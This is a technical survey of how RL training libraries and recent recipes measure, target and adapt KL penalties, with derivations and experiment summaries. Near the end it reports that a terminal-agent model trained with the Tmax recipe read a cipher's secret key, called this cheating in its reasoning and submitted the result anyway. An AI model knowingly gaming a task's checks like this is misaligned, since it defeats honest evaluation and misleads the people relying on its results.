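When the user puts the KL penalty in the loss, OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.ppo_trainer* passes the controller the same KL that it penalises. At each gradient step, the program computes this KL by comparing the current policy's log-probabilities with `base_action_log_probs`, which come from the initial model. It then multiplies the KL by β and adds the result to the loss. After training on the batch, it averages the KL over the gradient steps and passes the average to the controller. Ziegler et al.'s design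 also measures the KL it penalises, but puts the penalty in the reward.

The same function also holds `old_action_log_probs`, from the policy that generated the batch, which it uses for clipping. The two arrays have the same form, so if a programmer used the old log-probabilities in the KL calculation, the code would still run, but both the measurement and the penalty would switch to step KL. The run would then match the first row of the table instead of the third and have no reference penalty.

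Even when the KL is measured against the right policy, a target in the wrong unit can make β fall steadily, as the guide's wording would. LightRFT averages this KL over tokens, so if a user copied the guide's target of 6 nats per response, the controller would lower β as fast as it can even when the policy was exactly at the intended distance. A steadily falling β therefore does not prove that the program measures the wrong divergence. LightRFT keeps β fixed unless the user sets a target, so its default settings avoid the problem.

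There is no confirmed case of a controller receiving the wrong KL in OpenAI's code, the reproduction, TorchRL or LightRFT. The guide's error is confirmed only in its text, and the runaway coefficients calculated above are predictions about code that someone might write by following the guide.

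## TRL, RLlib and TorchRL: which divergence each setting refers to

Most people who train a model set a number in a library's configuration instead of writing a controller, and it is often unclear from the setting's name which KL the number applies to. `target_kl` is a limit on step KL in some libraries and a target for reference KL in others.

### TRL's two targets

TRL is Hugging Face's library for training language models after pretraining. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* puts its downloads at 3 million a month. Up to version 0.11.4, its PPO trainer kept a target for each divergence in the same configuration. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for that version, gives these defaults:

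| Setting | Default | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `adap_kl_ctrl` | True | adapt β instead of fixing it |
| `init_kl_coef` | 0.2 | starting value of β |
| `target` | 6.0 | target KL for the adaptive β |
| `horizon` | 10,000 | how slowly β adapts |
| `early_stopping` | False | end an update early if the KL is too high |
| `target_kl` | 1.0 | stop early when the KL exceeds this by over 50 per cent |

The descriptions of `target` and `target_kl` do not specify which policies the KL compares, but a copy of the trainer's code on Hugging Face shows which ones.

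In TRL, `target` refers to reference KL. The trainer sums the log-ratios between the current policy and the reference model over each response, averages the sums over the batch, and passes the result to the controller as `objective/kl`. The reward uses the same log-ratios, multiplied by β. TRL uses the Ziegler controller, and `target` is in nats per response.

The trainer computes these log-probabilities before the batch's gradient steps and changes β after them, so the measured KL doesn't reflect those steps until the next batch. With the default batch of 128 responses, β can change by at most 0.26 per cent per update, and at that rate it takes about 271 updates to double. The controller counts responses across all processes, so eight processes with 128 responses each would raise the limit to the 2 per cent used in the original style tasks.

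`target_kl` applies to step KL. If early stopping is on, the trainer computes an average after each pass over the batch. It subtracts each token's log-probability under the current policy from its log-probability under the previous policy, then averages the differences over all tokens in the last minibatch. If the average is above 1.5 times `target_kl`, the trainer makes no more passes over that batch. `target_kl` is in nats per token and has no effect on β or the reward.

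This check runs after the optimiser has taken its step, so it can only cancel later passes, although the code describes it as skipping the step. By default there are four passes of one gradient step each. The first reading is always zero because the trainer takes it before the policy has changed. The second reading reflects only the first step, but the trainer checks it after the second, so early stopping can cancel at most two of the four steps.

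The default threshold is also very loose. It allows 1.5 nats per token, over 600 times the larger of the two early step KLs measured in the reproduction of Ziegler et al.'s experiments.

### Setting `target_kl` to 6

A user who wants the policy to settle 6 nats from the reference model might set `target_kl` to 6. The trainer would ignore that value, because `target_kl` only controls early stopping, which is off by default. The run may still settle near 6 nats because `target` defaults to 6.0, so the user would have no reason to suspect a mistake. If the user wanted 12 nats and set `target_kl` to 12, the reference KL would still move toward 6.

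Turning on early stopping would make almost no difference. The threshold would be 9 nats per token. It would trigger only if the sampled tokens became about 8,000 times less likely, on a geometric average, within a single batch, which clipping alone makes very unlikely.

The opposite mistake does more damage. Suppose a user wants to limit each policy step to 0.01 nats, as in the PPO paper, and sets `target` to 0.01. The controller then adjusts β to keep the reference KL of a whole response at 0.01 nats, and raises β at its maximum rate whenever that KL is above 0.012. After 1,000 increases at that rate, β has grown about thirteenfold, from 0.2 to 2.6, and the penalty pulls the policy back to its starting point.

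### What else changes TRL's reading

In the old trainer, the meaning of `target` also depends on other settings. One is `kl_penalty`, which changes both the penalty and the value the controller receives. The default, `kl`, uses the log-ratio of each token. The alternatives are its absolute value (`abs`), half its square (`mse`), and the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position (`full`).

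The reproduction guide's three example tokens had log-ratios of −0.332, −0.043 and 0.635. The default setting gives 0.26 nats, and `mse` happens to give 0.26 too. With `abs`, positive and negative values no longer cancel, so the result is 1.01. A target of 6 therefore allows much less movement with `abs` than with the default.

The measured KL also depends on the reference model. If the user does not supply one, the trainer copies the model it is about to train, which is usually what the user wants for a new run. But if someone restarts from a saved checkpoint without supplying the original model, the checkpoint becomes the reference, so the measured KL returns to zero and the controller allows the policy to move another 6 nats.

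Training with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, avoids this problem. The trainer gets the reference probabilities by switching the adapter off, so restarting from a saved adapter does not change the reference.

Generation settings can also bias the KL estimate. Some, such as sampling only from the most likely tokens, produce responses that are not a fair sample from the policy. If the estimate is negative, the controller lowers β at its maximum rate, even if the true KL is above the target. The trainer warns the user when the mean KL falls below −1 nat and suggests checking the generation settings. Hugging Face's example code turns off these sampling restrictions.

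### A fixed coefficient replaces the controller

TRL introduced a replacement trainer, PPOv2, in version 0.9.3. The release notes, *pypi trl 0.9.3*, describe it as closer to OpenAI's PPO implementation. *Major and breaking changes* explains that version 0.12.0 removed the old trainer and renamed PPOv2 to PPO. The adaptive controller was removed with the old trainer. Lambert describes its removal as part of a wider return to a small fixed β or no KL penalty at all.

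In Hugging Face's current *PPO Trainer*, now in an experimental part of the library, `kl_coef` is a fixed coefficient that multiplies the reference KL and defaults to 0.05. The configuration has no `target`, `target_kl` or `early_stopping`. The new `kl_estimator` option selects either the plain log-ratio or Schulman's non-negative estimate.

A fixed β does not specify a distance. If scores were normally distributed with variance 1, as in the earlier illustration, the best policy for β = 0.05 would be 200 nats from the reference. A real run would probably stop long before that, so its final KL would depend heavily on the learning rate and training length. A user who wants a particular distance now has to monitor the KL and adjust β by hand.

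The current trainer makes the two divergences easier to tell apart. It logs reference KL as `objective/kl` and the approximate KL between consecutive policies as `policy/approxkl_avg`, and Hugging Face warns in its description of the second metric that the two are not the same.

Hugging Face tested this trainer on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 per cent for the model before reinforcement learning. The published command leaves `kl_coef` at its default. A fixed coefficient was good enough for this task, but Hugging Face did not report a matching run with the old controller, so it is unclear whether the old controller would have done better.

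### RLlib's version of the PPO rule

RLlib is the reinforcement learning library of Ray, a distributed computing framework. People use it for games, robots and control problems, and its standard PPO has no reference model. The target setting is `kl_target`, which RLlib describes only as a target value for KL divergence.

RLlib's target applies to step KL. An older Ray guide describes saving the old policy in each iteration and keeping the new one close to it. The loss code in Ray's *ppo tf policy* computes the KL from the previous action distribution to the current one, the same order as in the PPO paper.

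Ray's current source code sets the target to 0.01 and the starting β to 0.2. Each update makes 30 passes over 4,000 timesteps in minibatches of 128, or roughly 940 gradient steps, so the policy has many chances to move away from the one that collected the data. In the older of RLlib's two code paths, the controller changes β once, after all these steps. If several agents learn at once, each policy has its own β.

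RLlib's rule has the same form as the PPO paper's but different constants.

| | PPO paper | RLlib |
|---|---|---|
| Raises β when step KL is above | 1.5 × target | 2 × target |
| Multiplies β by | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lowers β when step KL is below | target / 1.5 | 0.5 × target |
| Multiplies β by | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Band for a target of 0.01 | 0.0067 to 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.02 |

A user asked whether the mismatch was a bug in the Ray forum thread *Diffrences between the PPO implementation and the origonal PPO paper*. A maintainer replied that he was not sure why the rules differed, and that RLlib 0.8.0 already had this version. He considered the difference marginal and advised against changing the rule, because that might break people's baselines and tuned settings. Another contributor guessed that the code followed an earlier draft of the paper.

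The maintainer is probably right that both rules keep the KL near its target, but β may settle better with RLlib's constants. RLlib leaves β unchanged when the KL is between 0.005 and 0.02. If each update fully optimises the penalised objective, halving β roughly quadruples the step KL, so a KL just under 0.005 rises to just under 0.02. Multiplying β by 1.5 cuts a KL just above 0.02 to about 0.009. Both results are within the band, so β does not keep alternating between increases and decreases, as it can under the paper's rule.

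RLlib's rule is also lopsided, because one increase followed by one decrease leaves β at three-quarters of its original value, while the paper's rule restores it. If noise pushes the KL above and below the band equally often, β drifts downwards. RLlib also responds more slowly to large steps, needing six increases to raise β at least tenfold, compared with four in the paper.

### Using the penalty and clipping together

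Schulman and colleagues tested clipping and the KL penalty separately, but RLlib uses both by default, with a clipping range of 0.3. In *Tradeoff between*, a question on Ray's forum, the user andoma asked why the configuration needed settings for both methods. The answer was that the PPO paper does not make them mutually exclusive and that RLlib's loss includes both.

If clipping alone keeps the step KL below 0.005, the controller halves β after every update until the KL penalty is negligible. RLlib logs the coefficient as `curr_kl_coeff`, so users can see whether this is happening. Losing the penalty may not matter much, since Andrychowicz and colleagues found that adding one to clipped PPO brought almost no gain.

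Another participant in the thread suggested turning the penalty off by setting both `kl_coeff` and `kl_target` to zero. This works only because `kl_coeff` is zero, and multiplying zero by 1.5 or 0.5 still gives zero. Setting `kl_target` alone to zero would strengthen the penalty, because any positive KL would be above the target and β would grow by half after every update. The current configuration has a switch for turning the penalty off, `use_kl_loss`.

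### TorchRL's two classes

TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, includes both controllers. `KLPENPPOLoss` adapts a penalty on step KL, and `AdaptiveKLController` adapts a penalty on reference KL. The documentation for each identifies the policies it compares, unlike the descriptions of TRL's old settings and RLlib's `kl_target`. However, the code for both controllers differs from the documentation in other ways.

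The documentation for TorchRL's `KLPENPPOLoss` describes the KL as between the old and new policies. The target, `dtarg`, is 0.01 by default, β starts at 1.0, and the factors for changing β are 2 and 0.5, as in the PPO paper. According to the documentation, β rises when the KL is above the target and falls when it is below. The source code also includes the paper's band, so with the default target, β stays the same when the KL is between 0.0067 and 0.015.

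More importantly, `KLPENPPOLoss` can change β each time it computes the loss, normally once per minibatch, whereas the PPO paper's algorithm changes it once per update. With the settings from the paper's robot experiments, `KLPENPPOLoss` would be able to change β 320 times per update.

At the start of each batch, the current and previous policies are identical, so the KL is zero and β halves with each minibatch until the KL rises into the band. If that takes ten minibatches, β falls by a factor of 1,024, and it can rise just as fast if the KL then goes above the band. The class therefore controls the KL within an update, as FixPO does, but its adjustments are much cruder than a rule that acts once per update would need.

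The class needs the full parameters of the previous policy's distribution, such as the mean and standard deviation for each robot joint. It calculates the KL exactly from these where a formula exists, and otherwise estimates it from samples. A few numbers per joint take little memory, but GPT-2 would require 50,257 numbers per token. A batch of 1,024 responses with 24 tokens each would need about 1.2 billion numbers, or 5 gigabytes at four bytes each. A sampled estimate of reference KL needs only one log-probability per token from each model.

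A newer option, `delay_actor`, makes the loss use a separate copy of the policy as the "old policy", instead of the policy that collected the data. If the program updates this copy a little after every gradient step, the copy becomes a moving average of recent policies. The KL then still measures recent movement, but it no longer resets to zero with each batch. The option is off by default.

### A controller that expects penalties, not KLs

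`AdaptiveKLController` is separate from the loss. The training program calls its `update` function with a list of numbers, which PyTorch's documentation describes as KL values. The class has no defaults for the target, the starting β or the horizon, so the user must set them.

The adaptive KL controller in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.utils* averages its inputs and divides the average by −β before comparing the result with the target. This gives the correct KL only if each input is a penalty of the form −β · KL, rather than the KL itself. TorchRL's own sampling class, `RolloutFromModel`, supplies penalties in this form.

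A user who follows the documentation and supplies KL values gets a very different result. Suppose β is 0.1, the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 12. The controller should raise β, but the code calculates

−12 / 0.1 = −120, and −120/6 − 1 = −21.

The controller clips the error to −0.2 and lowers β. Any positive KL has the same effect, so β keeps falling and the reference penalty shrinks toward zero, as it would under the reproduction guide's mistaken wording. Here the program compares the right policies, but the number it uses has the wrong sign and scale.

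`RolloutFromModel` also averages the penalty over a fixed number of token positions, 50 by default, and counts positions after the end of a response as zero. The result is the KL of the whole response divided by 50, so a user who wants 6 nats per response has to set the target to 0.12.

TorchRL also measures the horizon in values in the list, not in responses as OpenAI's code does, and `RolloutFromModel` adds one value per batch of responses. With a horizon of 10,000 and one batch per update, β changes by at most 0.002 per cent per update and takes about 35,000 updates to double. With batches of 512, a horizon of about 20 would match the speed of OpenAI's code.

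### The same name in other libraries

In Stable-Baselines3, a general reinforcement learning library, `target_kl` ends an update early when step KL grows too large, as it did in TRL's old trainer. A user on Ray's forum asked how to get the same behaviour in RLlib, in a thread titled *How to do early stopping in case of large kl divergence with ppo*.

In RL4LMs, a library for training language models, and in ByteDance's verl, `target_kl` instead sets a target for reference KL. The RL4LMs controller uses the error limit and gain from Ziegler et al., so β can change by up to 2 per cent per call at any batch size. If the user leaves `target_kl` unset, RL4LMs keeps β fixed.

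Copying a value between these libraries can therefore change which divergence a run controls. In Stable-Baselines3, a `target_kl` of 0.02 limits each update but not the policy's total drift over many updates. In RL4LMs, the same setting sets a target of 0.02 nats for the policy's divergence from the model it started as.

| Library | Setting | Default | KL measured | Unit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
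| TRL up to 0.11.4 | `target` | 6.0 | reference KL | nats per response | adapts β on reference KL |
| TRL up to 0.11.4 | `target_kl` | 1.0, with early stopping off | step KL | nats per token | ends the update early |
| RLlib | `kl_target` | 0.01 | step KL | nats per action | adapts β on step KL |
| TorchRL, `KLPENPPOLoss` | `dtarg` | 0.01 | step KL | nats per action | adapts β on step KL |
| TorchRL, `AdaptiveKLController` | `target` | none, must be set | reference KL | nats per response, divided by 50 with `RolloutFromModel` | adapts β on reference KL |
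| RL4LMs | `target_kl` | none, β fixed | reference KL | depends on the calling program | adapts β on reference KL |
| Stable-Baselines3 | `target_kl` | none, no limit | step KL | nats per action | ends the update early |
| verl | `target_kl` | 0.1, with β fixed | reference KL | nats per token | adapts β on reference KL in the reward, if switched on |

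## verl: an adaptive coefficient that governs only one of two KL penalties

verl, ByteDance's library for training language models with reinforcement learning, can penalise reference KL in the reward or in the loss. Its adaptive controller works only on the reward penalty, so a user can select an adaptive β, train with the loss penalty and get a fixed coefficient.

### Two penalties with separate settings

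verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* (2025), the library's guide to the algorithm, lists a separate group of settings for each penalty. Both penalties compare the current policy with the reference model, and both are off by default.

| | Penalty in the reward | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | `use_kl_in_reward` | `use_kl_loss` |
| Coefficient | `kl_ctrl.kl_coef`, default 0.001 | `kl_loss_coef`, default 0.001 |
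| KL estimator | `kl_penalty` | `kl_loss_type` |
| Adaptive β | yes, if `kl_ctrl.type` is `adaptive` | not available |

The source code confirms the last row. verl's function for creating a controller reads only the `kl_ctrl` settings, and the controller's update changes only its own stored coefficient. The adaptive version is Ziegler et al.'s controller. nano-verl's *PPO Ray Trainer* (2025), a copy of verl's documentation, shows the training loop passing the controller, there named `kl_ctrl_in_reward`, to the function that subtracts the penalty from the rewards.

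If a user sets `kl_ctrl.type` to `adaptive` and `target_kl` to 0.05 but enables only the loss penalty, the target has no effect. The loss coefficient stays at 0.001 for the whole run, however far the policy drifts. Each setting is valid on its own, so nothing looks wrong in the configuration file.

People who train with GRPO are most likely to make this mistake, because GRPO normally puts its penalty in the loss. An older configuration file in verl's documentation has the comment "True for GRPO" beside `use_kl_loss`.

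### One batch through the trainer

The guide's example command uses batches of 256 prompts and minibatches of 64. With one response per prompt and one pass over the batch, that makes four gradient steps. If the reward penalty is on, a batch goes through these stages:

1. The current policy writes the 256 responses.
2. The software computes each sampled token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model.
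3. The scorer rates the responses.
4. The software subtracts β times each token's log-ratio from that token's reward, and gives the average KL to the controller.
5. It computes the advantages from the reduced rewards.
6. It takes the four gradient steps.

verl stores the policy's log-probabilities from stage 4 as `old_log_probs`. They are "old" only relative to the gradient steps that follow. The controller uses them before those steps update the policy, so comparing them with the reference model's log-probabilities gives the current policy's reference KL.

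verl averages the log-ratios over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, so its default target of 0.1 is in nats per token. That is stricter than the 0.25 nats per token in Ziegler et al.'s released settings. But if responses grow from 500 to 2,000 tokens during training, as they may when a model learns to reason at length, the same target allows the total to rise from 50 nats to 200.

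The default settings also make the controller slow. With a horizon of 10,000 and 256 responses per batch, β changes by at most 0.5 per cent per update, so it takes about 136 updates to double at the fastest. If the KL stays below 0.08 nats per token for 500 updates, the controller only weakens an already small penalty, reducing β to about 0.00008, a thirteenth of its starting value.

### The KL that verl logs as `ppo_kl`

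The gradient steps reuse `old_log_probs` to compute PPO's probability ratio. Several of verl's loss functions average the old log-probability minus the new one over the sampled tokens, and the result is logged as `actor/ppo_kl`. This average estimates step KL, with the previous policy as the first argument.

Suppose a token's log-probability is −2.0 under the reference model, −1.5 when the policy samples it (the stored value), and −1.4 after one gradient step. The token contributes −1.5 − (−2.0) = 0.5 nats to the KL estimate that the controller uses and −1.5 − (−1.4) = −0.1 nats to `ppo_kl`.

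A user who sets `target_kl` to 0.1 therefore can't use `ppo_kl` to check whether the run is meeting that target. `ppo_kl` measures a different divergence, which can stay near zero for a whole run while the policy drifts far from the reference model.

One of verl's optional losses also penalises movement from the previous policy. It selects the tokens that most strongly combine a high log-probability with a high advantage, and adds the absolute log-ratio between the old and current policies, multiplied by `ppo_kl_coef`, to their loss. The adaptive controller doesn't change this coefficient either. With this loss, `ppo_kl` is an average of absolute values, so it isn't comparable with `ppo_kl` from the other losses.

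### Estimators k1, k2 and k3

Letting the controller adjust `kl_loss_coef` as well might fix the mismatch in verl, depending on which KL estimator the loss uses. Some estimators measure KL correctly, but the gradient the software computes from them does not pull the policy back.

Let π be the current policy, ρ the reference model and y a response sampled from π. The usual names for the three estimators are

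k1 = log( π(y)/ρ(y) ),

k2 = ½ · ( log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) )²,

k3 = ρ(y)/π(y) − 1 − log( ρ(y)/π(y) ).

k1 is the plain log-ratio and k3 is Schulman's non-negative estimate. Both equal KL(π‖ρ) on average. k2 does not: in the earlier yes/no example, where the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the current policy gives it 0.5, k2 averages 0.73 against a true KL of 0.51.

Hu (2025), in *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods*, points out that training uses these formulas to approximate the gradient of the KL as well as its value. The average of any estimate k is Σ π(y) · k(y), and changing the model's parameters changes both factors. By the product rule, and because ∇π = π · ∇log π, the gradient is

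Σ π(y) · ∇k(y) + Σ π(y) · k(y) · ∇log π(y).

A penalty in the loss supplies only the first sum, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. A penalty in the reward supplies only the second, because the software treats the reward as a constant multiplying ∇log π. Either way one sum is missing, so the gradient is correct only if the missing sum is zero or the remaining one is right for some other reason.

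One identity settles most of the cases. Probabilities always add up to 1, so

Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

For k1, ∇k1 is just ∇log π(y), since ρ does not depend on the parameters. The first sum is therefore zero. In the loss, k1 has no average effect and its gradient does not involve the reference model at all. The second sum must then be the whole gradient of the KL:

∇KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) · ∇log π(y).

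This is why Ziegler et al.'s penalty, which is k1 in the reward, is correct.

For k2, differentiating the square gives log(π/ρ) · ∇log π, which averages to the same expression. Using k2 in the loss therefore gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong.

For k3, the derivative is (1 − ρ/π) · ∇log π. The 1 averages to zero, which leaves

−Σ ρ(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(ρ‖π).

Using k3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, reduces KL(ρ‖π) instead of KL(π‖ρ), where π is the policy and ρ is the reference model. Using k3 in the reward is worse, because training then lowers KL(π‖ρ) while raising KL(ρ‖π). Since k3 equals k1 + ρ/π − 1, its contribution to the gradient in that case averages to ∇KL(π‖ρ) − ∇KL(ρ‖π).

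In the yes/no example, the policy's only parameter is now the log-odds of "yes", and the reference model's probability of "yes" stays at 0.9. The table shows how strongly each penalty pulls the policy towards the reference, on average, when the policy's probability of "yes" is too low (0.5) and too high (0.99).

| Penalty | Pull from 0.5 | Pull from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL(π‖ρ) | 0.549 | 0.024 |
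| k1 in the reward | 0.549 | 0.024 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.549 | 0.024 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | 0.090 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.149 | −0.066 |

The negative number means the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. At 0.99, "no" is ten times rarer than under the reference model. k3 is large for such a token, and subtracting a large penalty from the reward makes the token rarer still. k1 avoids this because it is negative for tokens that have become too rare, so the penalty becomes a bonus.

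### What a controller does through each route

With k1 in the loss, an adaptive controller could not reduce the KL. If the measured KL rose above its target, the controller would raise β, but the k1 term's average gradient would still be zero. The KL would stay high, and β would grow at its maximum rate for the rest of the run. The k1 term would also add random noise to every gradient, in proportion to β.

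The problem gets worse after the first gradient step on a batch, because the samples no longer come from the current policy. Averaged over responses from the previous policy, k1 equals a constant minus KL(previous‖current), so training that lowers this loss raises step KL. The user meant the coefficient to penalize reference KL, but it now rewards moving away from the previous policy, which is the opposite of what the PPO controller's penalty does.

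k2 and k3 in the loss both pull towards the reference model on fresh samples, so a controller can work through either. With k3 it would measure one direction of KL and penalise the other, and β would settle at a different value. The same choice arises in LightRFT, whose controller does adjust a loss coefficient.

Only k1 is safe to use in the reward. It is verl's default, but `kl_penalty` also accepts k2, k3 and the absolute log-ratio, even when the adaptive controller is on. These three are never negative, so in the case where "yes" has reached 0.99, they push the policy further from the reference. If the controller raised β in response to the growing KL, it would strengthen that push.

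Even with k1 in the reward, the penalty's effect can stop depending on β when verl's GRPO option computes the advantages. GRPO adds up each response's rewards, including the KL penalty, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose four responses to a prompt are all correct and have log-ratios of 10, 12, 14 and 16 nats. Their scores differ only through the penalty, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, and the advantages are 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16 whether β is 0.001 or 0.1. The controller's changes to β therefore have no effect on such groups. Turning off `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` removes the division and restores the effect of β.

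verl has a remedy for the wrong gradients in the loss. Adding a plus sign to the estimator's name, as in `k3+`, keeps the k3 value for the loss but substitutes the gradient of k2. Another possible remedy is to compute the KL exactly over the whole vocabulary at each position, which *The critical implementation detail of KL loss in GRPO* recommends when a KL penalty moves from the reward to the loss. The verl guide lists this option as `full`, but the code that should compute it raises a "not implemented" error.

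### One action or many tokens

The derivations above treat a response as a single action, but verl applies the estimators to each token. This makes a difference for k2 and k3 in the loss, but not for k1 in the reward, where the token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the response.

Suppose the first token of a response has a log-ratio of zero but leads to later tokens whose log-ratios total 5 nats. With k1 in the reward and β at 0.1, choosing that first token lowers the total reward by 0.5 points, so the policy learns to avoid openings that lead far from the reference model. With k2 applied to each token in the loss, the penalty's gradient at the first token is zero, so it corrects the later tokens without discouraging the opening that led to them.

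Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same expected gradient, and recommend either. Their proof treats the whole response as one action, so it does not cover k2 applied to separate tokens. Shah and colleagues split the KL of whole responses into per-token terms. They describe k3 in the loss as reducing the KL from the reference model to the policy at each token of text that the policy has written.

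Shah and colleagues built on Tang and Munos (2025), who had shown that some common ways of using KL estimates give biased gradients. They add that incorrect versions have spread into widely used libraries, and cite verl and TRL.

### Experiments on estimator and placement

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and used a program to check the answers. They sampled five responses per prompt, used a batch size of 256, and tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Their main runs took one gradient step per batch.

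| Placement | Result with one gradient step per batch |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | stable |
| k3 in the loss | stable |
| k1 in the loss | unstable at two of four β values for Qwen and three of four for Llama |
| k3 in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every β, for both models |

When training with k1 in the loss was stable, Qwen performed about as well as with no penalty, which is expected because the penalty's average gradient is zero. When Shah and colleagues took four gradient steps per batch instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every β. They suggest that the staler samples caused the collapse. The hidden bonus for step KL, which appears only from the second gradient step onward, may have contributed.

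Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss at β = 0.05. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6 per cent on two mathematics tests and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the science questions.

When the penalty is in both the reward and the loss, both sums in the product rule are present, so even k3 has the correct gradient on fresh samples. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps with β at 0.1. Using k3 in both places outperformed using it in the loss alone, which further supports the gradient explanation. It also gave the best results of any configuration on the science questions, while k1 in the reward was best on mathematics.

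They also tested asynchronous training, in which the model keeps learning while older copies of it generate responses. They used Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, with β at only 0.005. Training without a penalty was unstable. Putting k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it, but the other two placements did not.

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,300 mathematics prompts. For each batch, they sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts and took one gradient step, with β set to 0.5. Over about 200 steps, training with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. Using k2 or k3 in the loss restrained the policy and lowered its training reward, but k2 kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did, with less variation in reward.

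The two papers disagree about how harmful k1 in the loss is. Liu and colleagues found it useless, while Shah and colleagues found that it could destabilise training, sometimes at a β of only 0.05. Both results are consistent with a gradient that is zero on average but noisy, since the damage from the noise would depend on the model, the batch and the learning rate. Shah and colleagues found Llama more sensitive than Qwen, and Liu and colleagues tested only a Qwen model.

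They also differ on k3 in the loss. Liu and colleagues call it a first-order approximation of the correct gradient and warn that it can cause explosive updates. For a token that has become ten times rarer than under the reference model, k3 multiplies ∇log π by −9, while the correct factor is −2.3. For a token that has become much more common, the k3 factor never exceeds 1, so the pull toward the reference model is too weak. Shah and colleagues, however, found k3 in the loss stable in all their settings and object instead to its lower scores.

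Their advice on stale samples also conflicts. According to Liu and colleagues, PPO's correction for stale samples also covers k1 in the reward, whereas a penalty in the loss needs its own correction, which most software omits. Shah and colleagues argue that PPO's token-by-token ratios do not fully correct the KL of a whole response, so even k1 in the reward has a biased gradient when samples are stale. In their asynchronous runs, k1 in the reward still performed best.

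The main weakness of the performance comparisons is that they hold β constant across placements. As the yes/no example shows, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss apply penalties of different strengths at the same β, so the trained policies may have ended at different distances from the reference model. Shah and colleagues also found that a larger β lowered scores, so some of k3's disadvantage could come from a stronger effective penalty. A common KL target, as in Ziegler et al.'s experiments, would allow a fairer test of the two stable placements.

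## Reasoning and agent training in 2025 and 2026: dropping the reference penalty, limiting distance from the sampler

Several prominent training recipes of 2025 and 2026 have no reference penalty, so the Ziegler controller has nothing to adjust. They instead limit how far the model moves from the policy that generated its samples, mostly using constants.

### GLM-5, Kimi and TMax

GLM-5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes reasoning training with a version of GRPO without the KL term, which the team removed "to accelerate RL improvement". The report does not specify which policies that term compared, but GRPO normally penalises KL from the reference policy. Removing the term could well speed up training, because a reference penalty works against the reward once the policy has moved away from the reference.

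Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives another reason for dropping the reference penalty. A program that checks answers is much less prone to over-optimisation than a learned reward model, so the penalty is less necessary.

Moonshot AI's Kimi models dropped the reference model but kept a penalty. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the software samples several responses to each prompt from the previous policy, π_old, and minimises the average of

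( r(y) − r̄ − τ · log( π(y)/π_old(y) ) )²,

where r̄ is the mean reward of the responses and τ is a positive constant. Differentiating this and dividing by 2τ gives

−(r(y) − r̄) · ∇log π(y) + τ · log( π(y)/π_old(y) ) · ∇log π(y).

The first term is an ordinary policy gradient. The second is τ times the gradient of k2, with the previous policy in place of the reference model. The k2 term therefore penalises step KL, and τ has the same role as β in the PPO paper's penalty.

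The natural target of this loss is the previous policy tilted by exp(r/τ), but minimising the loss gives a slightly different policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that such losses are generally biased, by an amount that depends on the baseline. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, the previous policy is right half the time and τ is 0.5. The tilted policy would be right 88 per cent of the time, while the policy that minimises K2's loss would be right 83 per cent of the time. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses a baseline that adds a KL term to the mean reward. In this example, the added term raises the baseline from 0.5 to 0.72 and removes the bias.

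The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) applies the penalty to each token, as τ times the squared log-ratio, and adds a mask that removes the policy gradient from any token whose ratio falls outside a set interval with ends α and β. This β is therefore a bound on the ratio, not a KL coefficient. The β = 2 in GLM-5's settings is also a ratio bound.

Lambert is right that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. He also says they have no KL penalty, but he overlooks the step penalty in K2 and K2.5, so K3 may have one too.

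*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, from 21 to 33 per cent. In earlier experiments, training often collapsed after 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward overall, so the final recipe sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. Lambert, a co-author, cites this as an example of the reference penalty disappearing. The comparison is based on training reward, which would not show whether the penalty preserved skills that the tasks do not test.

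TMax also shows that checking programs can be wrong. A language model reviewed the original 14,601 tasks and classified 76 per cent as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 11 per cent as leaking the answer. Ivison and colleagues repaired most of these tasks and dropped the others they judged faulty. The trained model still sometimes cheated in evaluation. In one task it read a cipher's secret key directly, labelled this as cheating in its reasoning and submitted the result anyway, though the attempt scored zero. A reference penalty might not have prevented this, but the case for dropping the penalty is weaker when the reward has such flaws.

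### Why long agent runs drift from their sampler

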